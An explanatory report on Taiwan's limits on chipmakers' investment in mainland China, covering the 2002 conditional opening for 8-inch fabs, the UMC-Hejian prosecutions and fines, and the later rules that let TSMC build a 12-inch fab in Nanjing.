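# Taiwan's limits on chip factory investment in China as a precedent for outbound investment controls

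## From a ban to conditional approval, 1996 to 2002

Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to invest in mainland China, and until 2002 no company could get it for a factory that made chips. On 29 March that year the premier, Yu Shyi-kun, announced that the government would approve a small number of chip factories of an older type, for companies that had already built newer ones in Taiwan. This loosened Taiwan's outbound investment controls, the rules by which a government reviews, restricts or bans investment by its own people and companies in another country. The United States later tightened its own controls. US investors had been largely free to put money into Chinese technology until the Treasury set up its Outbound Investment Security Program, which bans some investments in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology and requires notice of others.

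### Foundries, wafers and process nodes

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips designed by other companies. In 2002, the world's two largest foundries were Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), both Taiwanese. *Taiwan's Dilemma Across the Strait* (Yang and Hung, 2003) puts the two companies' combined share of the world foundry market at about two-thirds. Taiwan's rules on chip investment in China therefore mainly affected these two firms.

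Those firms were then moving from 8-inch wafers, 200 mm across, to 12-inch wafers, 300 mm across. Chips cover the surface of the wafer, so area is what counts, and area grows with the square of the diameter:

(300/200)² = 1.5² = 2.25

The gain in chips is a little larger than the gain in area, because a bigger wafer loses a smaller share of its surface to incomplete chips at the edge. IT World Canada's *Taiwan eases restrictions on China chip investments* reports 2.5 times as many chips per wafer, with costs 30% lower once a 12-inch fab reaches volume production. But a typical 8-inch fab cost more than US$1 billion and a 12-inch one about US$3 billion, according to a Taiwanese foreign ministry official, Yi (易, 2004), in *全球化下的高科技半導體產業移轉*, a study of the chip industry's movement between countries. Owners could not simply convert old plants, because the new machines needed higher ceilings.

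A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named for a feature size that was then measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Newer nodes have smaller features, which fit more transistors into the same area. Wafer size and node tend to advance together, but one wafer size can be used for several nodes. Yi lists six for 8-inch fabs: 0.5, 0.35, 0.25, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.13 micron. The finest process in use in Taiwan in March 2002, the Taipei Times reported, was 0.13 micron, in the new 12-inch fabs. Taiwan ended up limiting both wafer size and node. If it had only restricted companies to 8-inch fabs, they could have made chips in China as fine as the best in Taiwan, though at a higher cost per chip. Limiting only the node would have let them build large, cheap, new 12-inch plants there for older chips.

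The node limit is harder to enforce than the wafer limit. An 8-inch fab can't be converted to a 12-inch one unnoticed, but Yang and Hung observe that the operator of a 0.25-micron fab could reach about 0.15 micron by modifying its machines. A government that limits the node therefore has to keep checking what the fab is doing.

### "No haste, be patient"

Taiwan legalised investment in the mainland only in the early 1990s, and restricted investment in chip fabs there from the start. In 1996 the government of the Kuomintang (KMT), the party that had ruled for half a century, adopted a "no haste, be patient" policy to cool what the Taipei Times (2000) called a "China investment fever". The policy capped each investment at US$50 million and barred investment in a list of products, including chips. Even without the ban, the cap would have covered only a twentieth of the US$1 billion price of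 a fab.

It is doubtful that the policy worked well outside chips. Many companies sent their money through third countries and subsidiaries to get round the cap. The Control Yuan (監察院), the branch of Taiwan's government that oversees the others, later criticized the Cabinet for this and compared Taiwan's approvals with Chinese statistics. By the end of June 2002, Taiwan had approved 24,771 investments in the mainland, worth US$21.4 billion. Chinese statistics for the same date showed 53,411 Taiwanese projects and US$31.5 billion actually invested. The two governments may have counted differently, but the size of the gap suggests that a great deal of money never went through the approval process.

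Chen Shui-bian of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won the presidency in March 2000. By that December, Tsai Ing-wen, who headed the Mainland Affairs Council, the Cabinet body for policy towards China, was discussing how fast and how far to relax the 1996 policy. Taiwan then went into recession, with unemployment of about 5%, as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization on 1 January 2002. In August 2001 Chen chaired an Economic Development Advisory Conference of party representatives, scholars, business leaders and workers. Its members included Morris Chang, the chairman of TSMC, and Robert Tsao, the chairman of UMC.

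The conference agreed on 322 proposals, and the slogan "active opening, effective management" replaced the old one. One proposal would have let companies that had invested in China without permission legalize their investments retroactively. This was relevant to UMC, which had helped set up Hejian, a foundry in Suzhou, that same year. In November the government dropped the US$50 million cap but kept the ban on chip factory investment.

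### The argument over the 8-inch fabs

Chang argued for allowing investment in China so that TSMC could reach customers there. He predicted that the Chinese chip market would grow by 20% a year for 20 years, which would make it 38 times as large. In a television interview, he said that TSMC intended to keep its headquarters and research in Taiwan, but that a company had to make wafers in China to enter the Chinese market. Costs were also lower in China. Yang and Hung report that building in Shanghai was 35% cheaper than in Taiwan and water was 60% cheaper.

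Chip executives also said that Taiwan was not the only possible supplier of 8-inch fabs. The Taipei Times counted four already in China in March 2002. Making chips at 0.25 micron was common there, and two of the four fabs planned to move to 0.18 micron. One of those two belonged to the Shanghai company SMIC, which reportedly planned to license the process from Toshiba of Japan and Chartered of Singapore. This was a serious point, because if foreign firms would sell China a finer process than the one Taiwan was withholding, Taiwanese companies were losing orders to a ban that denied China rather little.

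The economics ministry took the same side. Its minister, Tsong Tsai-yi, argued that 30% of Taiwan's wafer capacity stood idle and employed nobody, so moving it would not affect the job market. That was true during a slump, but the same lines might have needed workers again in the next upturn.

Lee Teng-hui, the former president under whom the 1996 policy had begun, opposed them, as did the Taiwan Solidarity Union (TSU), a small party that looked to him for guidance. Groups of professors and engineers joined the opposition, and nearly a thousand people marched on 9 March 2002. Wen Hsu, vice-president of an engineers' association, told a newspaper that Taiwan had already lost its 6-inch production and would lose 8-inch and then 12-inch. Other critics feared for Taiwan's safety. Huang Tien-lin called the industry a "silicon shield", arguing that the United States would come to Taiwan's help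 as long as American computer makers depended on the island.

Tsai Ing-wen gave the opponents their best-known image when she told the legislature that letting the wafer makers go to China would be like releasing two tigers, which would eat the rabbits there and then come home to eat the Taiwanese ones. Yang and Hung list her among the opponents, but her position seems to have been more conditional. By late March she was back in the legislature, explaining how the government would monitor the investments and insisting that she would not let the companies go without such a mechanism.

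According to one newspaper estimate, moving 8-inch fabs to China would eliminate 17,000 jobs by 2005. The head of the government's labour council, citing the Industrial Technology Research Institute, forecast a loss of 18,000 if new 12-inch plants failed to fill the gap. Taiwanese chipmakers were meanwhile promising ten more 12-inch fabs within five years, with an estimated 20,000 jobs. These last two figures implied a range from a loss of 18,000 jobs, if the companies built nothing, to a small gain, if they built everything they had announced. Neither side could know the outcome, but the government could make the new fabs a condition of moving the old ones.

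The opponents had better numbers on capital. The Control Yuan found that by March 2002 Taiwan's listed companies had sent NT$197.8 billion to the mainland and brought back NT$2.3 billion, or 1.18%. Companies often reinvest what new factories earn, so the low figure is weaker evidence than it seems, but it was awkward for ministers who had promised that profits would return to Taiwan.

The public had no clear preference. Two surveys in late March found barely more support than opposition for lifting the ban, and one in early April found 27% in favor, 30% against and 33% who did not know enough to say.

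### The decision of March 2002

The TSU had only 13 seats in the legislature, but the DPP needed them against the KMT and its allies. The TSU demanded that 12-inch production in Taiwan be running at full speed before any 8-inch fab moved to China. In March, TSU officials announced that the Cabinet had agreed to consider this, and they called off a protest in return.

Ministry officials had been drafting several kinds of controls. TIPLO's *Draft of the management mechanism for 8-inch wafer fabrication plants* (2002), a press summary by a Taipei law firm, describes a limit of 200 billion (presumably New Taiwan dollars) on the whole industry's investment and a swap in which a company would build one 12-inch fab in Taiwan for each 8-inch fab it moved out. A panel under Vice Economics Minister Chen Ruey-long then recommended letting foundries relocate 8-inch fabs with some restrictions, according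 to Semiconductor Digest's *Taiwan government eases ban on companies wishing to do business in China* (2002).

The policy that Yu announced on 29 March had a simple core. Taiwanese companies could set up no more than three 8-inch fabs in China by 2005. A company could apply only after it had built a 12-inch fab in Taiwan and reached volume production there. Plants that reused old equipment would come first, and the government would discuss rules for new equipment in two years' time. Yu wanted Taiwan to become the world centre of 12-inch manufacturing, and he expected eight new 12-inch fabs by 2005, which he counted as equal to twenty 8-inch ones. (By area eight would equal eighteen. His figure fits the 2.5-fold gain in chips.)

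The government wanted to keep Taiwan at least five years ahead of China in chipmaking. To do this, it set a fixed limit of 0.25 micron on the technology that Taiwanese companies could take to China. On Yi's list of nodes, that was three steps behind the 0.13 micron then in use in Taiwan. The limit did not apply to a Chinese fab using technology licensed from Japan, so it could not by itself guarantee a lead of any length.

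The 0.25-micron threshold also matched one in US export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad and then restricted sales to China of equipment for making chips finer than 0.25 micron. The match was probably deliberate, since Taipei's draft controls named "international synchronization" among their principles. Business leaders cited the American limit as one reason why advanced production would stay in Taiwan anyway. But the limit did not stop other countries from selling such equipment to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated export controls, gave no member a veto over another's sales. Yi cites a 2002 study by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that Japan and the European Union did not regard Chinese purchases of advanced chip equipment as a threat. The same study found that China's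 lag behind the United States in chipmaking had shrunk from seven to ten years to under two.

### The rules of August 2002

The Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) turned the policy into rules in stages. On 24 April it moved 8-inch fabs off the list of barred investments, where chip design, testing and packaging stayed. On 9 August it issued guidelines for examining and supervising the applications, which it would accept from 12 August. TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China Open* (2002) gives six conditions:

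1. The applicant must be a wafer manufacturer based in Taiwan.
2. It must have invested in a 12-inch fab in Taiwan and achieved "basic mass production" there, which means that customers have inspected and approved the process and the fab has shipped wafers against their orders.
3. It must keep control of the company in China and, in principle, invest in it directly.
4. An applicant that contributes existing equipment from an old fab has priority.
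5. The fab in China must use a process of 0.25 micron or coarser.
6. Intellectual property that the Chinese company obtains but that should belong to the applicant must go to the applicant.

Accounts differ on whether the second condition included a waiting period. Semiconductor Digest (2002), citing the ministry, called six consecutive months of 12-inch mass production the key requirement. TIPLO's list of the August conditions includes no such period. The ministry's April principles, summarised in TIPLO's *Application for investing in an 8” wafer fabrication facility in Mainland China* (2002), required more than six months, as did the July draft in TIPLO's *Wafer Fab Investing in Mainland China Must Reserve Controlling Power* (2002). The most likely explanation is that the six months still applied and the August summary omitted them, but this is a guess without the Chinese wording of the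 guidelines.

A company that met the conditions received an investment permit from an examining group. Before it could go ahead, it also needed an export permit from a group of experts, which had a stricter requirement for the company's 12-inch fab in Taiwan. The fab had to have reached production on an "economic scale" by the time the machines left for China. The April principles set no figure for this. A specialist committee would consider market conditions, costs, output value and the share of good chips.

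Taiwan was also tightening its own export controls. TIPLO's *Executive Yuan to list Mainland China in hi-tech commodities restricted regions* (2002) describes a plan to make China a restricted destination alongside North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya, and to add 8-inch equipment for 0.25 micron and finer to the restricted goods. Violations would carry up to two years in prison. The plan overlapped with the investment rules only at 0.25 micron, the most advanced process that the MOEA would approve. A fab at that level would need equipment covered by the export controls.

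After approval, the company had to report periodically on the progress of its investment, its finances, technology, capacity use, marketing, research and payroll. The ministry wanted to track wafer sales in Taiwan and China and any change in the technology gap between them. A company that reported late or falsely could lose its permit if the ministry judged the failure serious. The ministry would also either ask other agencies to stop subsidising the company's research and training and cut off its longer-term loans, or reject the company's later applications. Most of these penalties targeted the parent company's benefits in Taiwan, which was sensible because the ministry had no inspectors in Shanghai.

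### An application in December 2002

Suppose a foundry called Northgate, based in Hsinchu, Taiwan's main chip cluster, applies in December 2002 to move an old 8-inch, 0.18-micron line to Shanghai. It has net assets of NT$120 billion and a 12-inch fab that shipped its first approved wafers in September. It would make the move through a Cayman Islands subsidiary, of which it owns 70% and a Chinese partner owns 30%.

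Northgate meets the first condition because it is a Taiwanese wafer manufacturer, whereas a chip design firm or an investment fund with the same plan would fail. It also meets the second condition as TIPLO words it, because its 12-inch fab has customers' approval and has shipped orders. If the six months apply, it must wait until March 2003. Most of the industry would have failed the second condition, because in reality only TSMC and UMC had 12-inch fabs in Taiwan. A 70% stake gives Northgate control. The Cayman subsidiary is a problem. The words "in principle" leave some room for argument, but sending the money directly would be safer.

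The old machines give Northgate priority, and they may also be all it can afford. A preliminary plan of March 2002 tied investment in China to a company's assets, at rates of 40%, 30% and 20%. The Taipei Times describes these as flat rates for small, medium and large companies, but its own figures, NT$55.5 billion for TSMC and NT$47.5 billion for UMC, come out only if 40% applies to the first NT$5 billion of assets, 30% to the next NT$5 billion and 20% to the rest. For Northgate, in billions:

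(0.40 × 5) + (0.30 × 5) + (0.20 × 110) = 2 + 1.5 + 22 = 25.5

Moving used equipment into an 8-inch plant cost about NT$22 billion, while building a new plant cost about NT$35 billion. If the March formula held, Northgate could afford only the first option.

The current plan fails the fifth condition because the line runs at 0.18 micron and the most advanced process allowed is 0.25 micron. Waiting will not change this, so Northgate has to pick an older line. It could then meet the sixth condition by drafting contracts and get the investment permit.

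Northgate still cannot move the machines to China. Its 12-inch fab made its first shipments only three months ago and is unlikely to count yet as production on an economic scale. The company cannot work out when it will, because the committee has not published a threshold. The wait could be long: TSMC, the first company to go through the process, passed the first stage in February 2003 and the second only in May 2004. Northgate's choice of which line to move therefore depends on the node ceiling, and the timing depends on its 12-inch production in Taiwan. The three-fab limit does not constrain Northgate, since the ministry had approved no fabs by the end of 2002. Under the March formula, TSMC and UMC could each have paid for two used plants, so the limit would have started to matter only if both had spent nearly all they were allowed.

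## The Hejian case, 2001 to 2011

Former UMC employees were building an 8-inch fab in Suzhou while the ministry was still drafting its permit rules. Their company, Hejian, had registered there in November 2001, when Taiwan still banned all investment in mainland chip factories. UMC helped Hejian with advice, engineers and customers, but apparently not with money. Taiwan's prosecutors, regulators and courts spent most of the next decade arguing about whether this help was legal.

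The fullest account comes from an investigation that the Control Yuan completed in 2011. UMC's former chairman, Robert Tsao, and former vice-chairman, John Hsuan, had asked it to impeach the officials who pursued them and the Supreme Court judges who reopened their case. The Control Yuan reviewed 54 volumes of files and reproduced long extracts from the charges and judgments.

### The fab in Suzhou

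On paper, Hejian belonged to foreign investors. Frank Yu, a Chinese-American businessman, chaired a British Virgin Islands holding company that owned Hejian through two other companies, Oakwood Associates and Invest League. Hejian's chairman, a former UMC manager named Hsu, told investigators that Yu had started with a little under US$100 million. The two men then raised more than US$200 million in the United States and Japan, from venture funds and from chip companies such as Xilinx. Banks in China, most of them foreign-owned, lent over US$300 million more.

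The fab began trial production in May 2003. According to Hejian's website, it had a 0.18-micron process by September, one node finer than Taiwan's 0.25-micron limit. It could make 14,000 wafers a month by December and 16,000 by March 2004, when it broke even for the month.

### What the prosecutors alleged

Taipei investigators opened a file on UMC in May 2004, and the MOEA's Investment Commission sent them a tip-off the following month. Prosecutors in Hsinchu took over the case and tapped phones that winter. On 15 February 2005 about 70 officers searched nine offices and homes, waiting until the stock market had closed. The prosecutors had already barred Hejian's chairman and 16 engineers from leaving Taiwan.

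In January 2006 prosecutors indicted Tsao, Hsuan and a third executive, Cheng, who had run a UMC investment subsidiary, for breach of trust and false accounting. They alleged that the three men had given away UMC's assets without asking the board or the shareholders, and had then left the arrangement out of the accounts. The charges did not include investing in China without permission, which the ministry dealt with separately through fines.

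According to the prosecutors, Tsao and Hsuan made a deal with Yu in August 2001. Yu's group would put up the money and UMC would provide nearly everything else, under the code name "HJ" or "8N". (UMC called its own 8-inch fabs 8AB, 8C and so on.) UMC was to supply machinery first. In January 2002 its board approved selling old 8-inch equipment, for processes of 0.25 micron and coarser, to a broker called Happy Wealth Holdings for US$255 million. The prosecutors believed the broker would pass the machines to Hejian. On 1 April two newspapers reported on Hejian and the sale. UMC cancelled the sale on 3 April, citing a recovery in demand for chips.

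UMC staff still went to work for Hejian. Hsu resigned on December 31, 2001, and, according to the indictment, took 38 colleagues with him. More than a hundred others followed, attracted by salaries 1.23 times their old ones and a promise of shares. About 60 engineers worked from an office in Hsinchu under a different company name until the fab was ready. The prosecutors also found that UMC paid NT$6.3 million in 2002 to employees who had already left.

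The indictment described two further kinds of help. UMC's computer department had built a link, which Hejian's staff called the "internet café", that let Hejian's engineers read and download UMC data, including records of past production faults and of how many good chips each process yielded. UMC's planners also allegedly treated Hejian as one of UMC's own fabs when they allocated orders. In 2004 Hejian used more than 95% of its capacity and made about US$55 million, none of which went to UMC's shareholders.

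### Tsao's defence

In two open letters in early 2005, Tsao called Hejian a "friendly company" that UMC had advised but not invested in. He told investigators that his main aim in helping Hejian was to hold back SMIC, UMC's new rival in Shanghai, and that any reward from Hejian was secondary. Yu had promised at the start that Hejian would compensate UMC, and the two companies might merge when the time was right.

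They put none of this in writing. Tsao gave two reasons in his second letter. One was that Hejian was short of money, and UMC might lose more than it gained by haggling. The other was that the government allowed neither investment nor technology transfer, so UMC could offer only help with management, which nobody knew how to price. In March 2005, a month after the raids, Yu confirmed in correspondence with Hsuan that UMC would receive 15% of Hejian's holding company, a stake with a book value of about US$110 million.

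UMC's executives knew what the law allowed. Hsuan had told a managers' meeting around the end of 2001 that they could help Hejian with management as long as they provided no technology, money or important staff. The head of administration later estimated that over 200 people had left UMC for Hejian. He said he had tried to keep the best engineers and those from the 12-inch fab, but was content for the others to go to a friendly company rather than a competitor. UMC had laid off 266 people in July 2001 alone, so it is plausible that many of those who went to Hejian wanted to leave.

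The share offer came after the raids, which is less helpful to Tsao. The prosecutor in charge argued that UMC would never have received its 15% without them, and so he had saved its shareholders a great deal of money. Tsao reportedly joked that the investigators had done him a big favour.

### Three acquittals

The Hsinchu District Court acquitted all three men in October 2007, and the High Court upheld the verdicts in December 2008. The prosecutors appealed again in the cases of Tsao and Hsuan, and in December 2009 the Supreme Court overturned their acquittals and ordered a retrial.

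The Supreme Court thought the lower courts had left too much unexplained. It asked why a Hejian manager had sent Tsao and Hsuan monthly notes on the fab's progress, and why UMC had put Hejian employees on its own promotion list in September 2002. It was also unclear why UMC had paid 26 people after they left. The lower courts had refused to call Yu as a witness, saying they could not tell who he was, although the prosecutors had supplied his date of birth and two addresses. The Supreme Court thought the charges were "not entirely without basis".

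In September 2010 the High Court acquitted Tsao and Hsuan again. Relying on letters from the central bank and the finance ministry, it found no transfers between Hejian and the accounts of the two men, UMC or UMC's subsidiaries. It accepted that the monthly notes were an exchange of information between friendly companies, that the promotion list was only for reference, and that the late payments were bonuses from 2000 that UMC had spread over two years. Witnesses said that the "internet café" carried customers' data with their consent, and that UMC had refused requests for more sensitive material. Yu had left Taiwan that June and not returned, so no court ever heard him.

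Some of the prosecutors' evidence was poor. They offered a draft agreement for the purchase of an old 8-inch line and read "T" in it as Taiwan and "C" as China. The finance chief of CSMC, another Chinese chipmaker, testified that he had written the draft as a proposal to UMC. The letters stood for Tsao and CSMC's chairman, Chen.

But the court was also generous to the defence. Two days before Hejian's founding, a UMC vice-president had signed an agreement with Suzhou officials, in UMC's name, for a site that he admitted was roughly where Hejian's fab now stood. He testified that it was only a letter of intent, of a kind he often signed to please his hosts, and that his chairman had rejected the idea as illegal. The court concluded that the document had nothing to do with Hejian, because it did not mention the name. The court also dismissed as false a credit agency's report that UMC had set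 up Hejian through Oakwood, because prosecutors had indicted the agency's general manager over it. By then another court had already acquitted him. (The report was still weak evidence, since the agency had subcontracted the inquiry to a firm in Beijing.)

The finding on money is also incomplete, because bank records in Taiwan could not show who was behind the companies in the British Virgin Islands. In 2008 prosecutors obtained details of two of these companies through the Egmont Group, a network of national agencies that share financial intelligence. The islands' agency had supplied the details as intelligence only, and it protested three times after learning that a prosecutor had attached them to a court filing. When the judge asked whether the prosecution would formally request evidence, the prosecutor declined because it would take too long, and the court never examined the material.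 Some of Hejian's early money may have come from UMC or its executives, but nobody proved it.

Breach of trust requires harm to the company, so even a secret deal would not have been enough for a conviction, and the courts found no harm. UMC's most comparable fab had been close to full since mid-2003, so the customers it sent to Suzhou might otherwise have gone to competitors. UMC was also due to receive 15% of Hejian, and in June 2005 its shareholders had voted to endorse everything Tsao had done. On the accounting charge, the High Court held that Yu's promise was too vague to report as a likely gain. An accounting expert had testified that the duty to disclose commitments covered those UMC made, not those it received.

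The prosecutors did not appeal again, and the acquittals became final that October. The Control Yuan then rejected the request for impeachments. It found that the wiretaps and searches were lawful, and that the use of the Egmont material was improper but not seriously so. It accepted that the case had damaged UMC's reputation and its plans in China. It asked the justice ministry to consider how to distinguish business judgement from crime, and asked the Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, whether judges had screened the indictment properly. It did not examine whether the investment rules had worked.

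### Three fines

The fines followed a separate path from the criminal case:

| Date | Fined by | Who | Amount | Reason | Result by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | MOEA | Hsu, Hejian's chairman | NT$2 million | Investing in Hejian without permission | Cabinet annulled it in October 2008 |
| April 2005 | Financial Supervisory Commission | Tsao | NT$3 million | Failing to disclose UMC's ties with Hejian | Court annulled it in December 2007, final in November 2009 |
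| February 2006 | MOEA | UMC | NT$5 million | Investing in Hejian without permission | Court upheld it in July 2010, UMC appealed |

The ministry fined both Hsu and UMC for founding Hejian. In 2004 it treated Hsu, acting through Oakwood, as the company's only investor, but two years later it decided that UMC had been an investor from the start. The Cabinet annulled Hsu's fine because the ministry had not established the facts properly.

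Tsao was fined over what UMC had told its shareholders. According to a leaked cable from the US mission in Taipei, the American Institute in Taiwan's *UMC CHAIRMAN FINED, INVESTIGATIONS CONTINUE* (2005), he was fined NT$600,000 for not disclosing in 2002 that UMC was helping Hejian in exchange for an oral promise. The other NT$2.4 million, the maximum, was for announcing a board decision about Hejian on 17 March 2005, 13 days after the meeting, when the law allowed two. The Taipei Times reported that the financial regulator traced the first contacts with Hejian to between late 2000 and mid-2001, earlier than the deal the prosecutors described.

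Of the three fines, only UMC's own was still in effect in 2011, when the appeal against it was before the Supreme Administrative Court. It was also the only one that required a court to decide whether UMC's help was an investment.

### When help counts as investment

Article 35 of the Cross-Strait Act, Taiwan's statute on relations with the mainland, requires permission to invest there. A company that exchanges cash or machines for shares in a Chinese fab is clearly investing. One that trains the fab's engineers under a contract for a fixed number of shares is doing much the same, with know-how in place of cash. A company that gives free advice and hopes for goodwill is hard to call an investor. UMC's case fell between these because UMC was promised some return, but the promise named no amount and UMC could not have enforced it.

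UMC had helped to plan the fab and its equipment, solved production problems, allocated orders, handled accounts and prepared for a stock market listing, and had been offered 15% in return. The ministry considered all this together and concluded that UMC had taken part in founding a new company in China. In July 2010 the Taipei High Administrative Court agreed. It held that UMC had contributed "specialised technology" as its capital, and stretched that term to cover knowledge of management and sales as well as production. It also found that UMC had directed Hejian's dealings with customers.

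Two months later, the High Court looked at largely the same evidence in the criminal case and found no proof of an investment. It criticised the administrative court for treating facts as agreed when UMC disputed them, and said it was not bound by that court's ruling. The criminal judges also needed proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and proof of an investment abroad would not by itself have shown harm to UMC's shareholders. The 15% stake helped the defence in the criminal case because it showed that UMC had been paid for its help, but it helped the government in the administrative case because the payment was in shares.

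The administrative court's view makes more sense for a government trying to control technology. If know-how counts as investment only when it is priced in a contract, companies can avoid the rule by agreeing the price later. But the view is hard on companies, which may not know whether they have invested until years afterwards. If Yu had broken his promise, UMC would have given the same help, but the ministry would have had a much weaker case.

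The ministry might have avoided this problem by relying on the law's restrictions on technological cooperation with mainland companies, which the Taipei Times (2006) explained when UMC announced its appeal. Such cooperation does not depend on owning shares. However, the ministry would presumably have had to show which technology had been transferred, and the evidence was thin. Hsu said in custody that Hejian had very probably infringed UMC's patents, but he later said that only an expert could tell. Much of what Hejian gained was its engineers' knowledge, and it is not obvious that an engineer who resigns and takes a job in Suzhou has made an investment.

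### The price of getting caught

UMC's fine came to about US$155,000. Set against the stake:

155,000 / 110,000,000 ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14%

The Investment Commission had told the American diplomats that UMC could be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$790,000), which was only 0.7% of the US$110 million book value of its 15% stake in Hejian. The ministry fined it NT$5 million, possibly because it applied the version of the Act in force in 2001. The book value may have been too high. In 2009 UMC announced that it would buy the other 85% of Hejian for US$285 million, a price that would value the 15% stake at about US$50 million and make the fine 0.3% of it. Later fines were not much heavier. In January 2023 the ministry fined the electronics maker Hon Hai (Foxconn) NT$10 million after a subsidiary bought into a Chinese chip company without approval, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

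The ministry had a stronger means of pressure, because UMC needed its permission to accept the 15% stake. The American Institute in Taiwan thought UMC was unlikely to get permission under the rules of the time, since Hejian was already using technology that Taiwanese companies could not take to China. But the economics minister, Ho Mei-yueh, had reportedly hinted that UMC might be allowed some other form of payment. If UMC expected such a compromise, it had little reason to fear a refusal.

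In the cable, the American Institute in Taiwan judged that the fines so far were low compared with what UMC stood to gain, and that without serious penalties other companies would see little reason to obey. It concluded that Taiwan's limits were failing to keep advanced technology out of China and were putting companies that followed the rules at a disadvantage. A diplomat wrote this two months after the raids, and the United States had its own interest in stricter enforcement. Still, the dates support the conclusion, since Hejian was making 16,000 wafers a month, with a finer process than the rules allowed, two months before TSMC had permission to ship its machines.

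UMC's executives suffered more than the fines suggest, since they spent more than four years under indictment. But the charges were about hiding the arrangement from UMC's board and shareholders. If Tsao had told both at the start and won their approval, prosecutors would have had very little to charge him with, and Hejian could still have received the same engineers, advice and orders.

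## How the ceiling rose and what the limits achieved, 2003 to 2026

During most of the Hejian affair, TSMC was the only Taiwanese company with permission to make chips in China. Its 8-inch fab was in Songjiang, a district of Shanghai. The ministry did not let the fab's machines leave Taiwan until May 2004, so the 2003 opening date given in *Taiwan to Ease Restrictions on 12-inch Fab Investment in Mainland China* (Liu, 2015) is probably when TSMC set up the subsidiary.

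### The 8-inch fabs

Two memory chip makers, Powerchip and ProMOS, applied for permits to invest in China around the end of 2004 and were still waiting a year later. The economics minister, Ho Mei-yueh, could not have loosened the rules on her own. The Taipei Times reported in December 2005 that the National Security Council and the Mainland Affairs Council had the final say, and relations with China were poor. Powerchip said it would not move its machines even with a permit, because it would lose money making 0.25-micron chips, while ProMOS thought it could make a small profit.

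By then SMIC was making memory chips in China at 0.13 micron and 90 nanometres (0.09 micron), both finer than the 0.25 micron ceiling. So the ceiling was stopping Taiwanese companies from making chips in China that a Chinese company could already make.

The ministry approved both applications in December 2006, still at 0.25 micron, according to Taiwan Today's *MOEA panel reviews, approves PRC-bound IT investment bids* (2006). Together with TSMC's fab, they filled the three places the government had offered in 2002. Around the turn of the year, the government also raised the ceiling to 0.18 micron, a process Hejian already had.

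### 12-inch fabs, first by purchase and then by construction

Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT became president in 2008 and sought closer ties with Beijing. In January 2010, the day before the first round of talks on a trade agreement, Taiwanese media reported that chipmakers would be allowed to invest in Chinese counterparts. *Taiwan lets chip firms invest in China* (2010) attributes the change to pressure from business.

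The Cabinet approved the new rules on 10 February and published them on 26 February. The law firm Lee and Li summarised them in *Amendments to the Negative List for Investments in Mainland China*. Companies could now merge with Chinese chipmakers or buy shares in them. An 8-inch fab in China had to use technology at least two generations behind the investor's in Taiwan, and needed approval from a Key Technology Committee. The limit of three 8-inch fabs stayed. Larger fabs remained off limits in principle, but the government could make exceptions for mergers and share purchases. The rules also opened chip packaging and testing to investment, though projects above US$50 million needed committee approval.

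TSMC complained that this left too little room to gain market share in China, according to element14 Community's *Taiwanese semiconductor companies 'could invest in China'*. But the exception for share purchases was broad, because a company could buy shares in a Chinese company that then built a fab. That is much like building one, except that a Chinese partner owns part of it. By August 2015 UMC was building a new 12-inch fab in Xiamen through a venture with the city government and a Fujian electronics group, and Powerchip had signed a deal for another in Hefei.

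This was an odd result for a policy meant to protect technology. TSMC's spokesperson, Elizabeth Sun, said that a company could guard its trade secrets better in a fab it wholly owned. *Taiwan May Ease Rules on Chip Investments in China* (Patterson, 2015) reports that other Taiwanese chipmakers saw sole ownership as crucial for the same reason.

The ministry accepted this view in August 2015. Li's *MOEA eases China investment rule* reports the reasons that the vice-minister, Shen Jong-chin, gave at a press conference. Intel and Samsung already had 12-inch plants in China, and TSMC had asked the government several times to let it follow. Beijing was planning to raise 120 billion yuan (US$18.75 billion) for its own chip industry. Shen also said that Taiwan's display panel makers had failed to win a share of the Chinese market, and that he did not want chipmakers to fail in the same way. Taiwan's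 economy was also weak, with exports down for six months in a row.

On 4 September 2015, the government adopted the change, allowing Taiwanese companies to build and wholly own up to three 12-inch fabs in China, using technology at least one generation behind their own best. Chu Ping, the Investment Commission's spokeswoman, told AFP that the move was "already a bit late" (*Taiwan relaxes law on tech production in China*, 2015).

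According to Liu, the draft also barred applicants from borrowing from Taiwanese banks and from cutting jobs in Taiwan to pay for the new plant, and it required them to make a matching investment at home. The ministry also wanted them to do more advanced research in Taiwan and to buy materials there. A 12-inch fab cost NT$100 billion to NT$150 billion, so TSMC was probably the only company that could afford one under these terms.

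### The node gap at Nanjing

TSMC (2015) announced on 7 December that it had applied to build a wholly owned fab in Nanjing. The plant would process 20,000 12-inch wafers a month and start making 16 nm chips in the second half of 2018. Its monthly output would equal 45,000 8-inch wafers by area, nearly three times Hejian's output when it first broke even.

At first sight the application broke the rule. TSMC's newest commercial process in Taiwan in 2015 was also 16 nm, so a one-generation gap allowed nothing finer than 20 nm in China. But the ministry approved the project in early February 2016, as Clarke (2016) reported in *TSMC's 300mm Chinese Wafer Fab Wins Approval*, for up to US$3 billion. According to DV Hardware, TSMC would first have to prove that it had begun making 10 nm chips in Taiwan, and only then could it move equipment to Nanjing. The ministry was therefore measuring the gap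 when the machines left, more than when the company applied:

| TSMC's newest process in Taiwan | Finest process allowed in China |
|---|---|
| 16 nm | 20 nm |
| 10 nm | 16 nm |
| 7 nm | 10 nm |

TSMC reached volume production at 10 nm around the end of 2016 and at 7 nm in 2018. By the time the Nanjing fab opened, its 16 nm process was two generations behind TSMC's newest, and the rule would have allowed TSMC to apply to make 10 nm chips there. TSMC had settled its plans three years earlier, so this is only weak evidence that costs and customers determined what the fab made at least as much as the rule did.

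A gap keeps the ceiling a constant distance behind each company's best process, so the ceiling rises whenever a company brings a new process into production at home. The ceiling also varies between companies, so when TSMC could take 20 nm to China, a rival whose best process was 28 nm could take only 40 nm. The fixed ceiling of 2002, by contrast, became stricter every year without anyone deciding that it should. At 0.25 micron, it was three nodes behind Taiwan's best in 2002 and four once TSMC was making 90 nm chips. Ministers had to win an argument about China each time they wanted to relax it.

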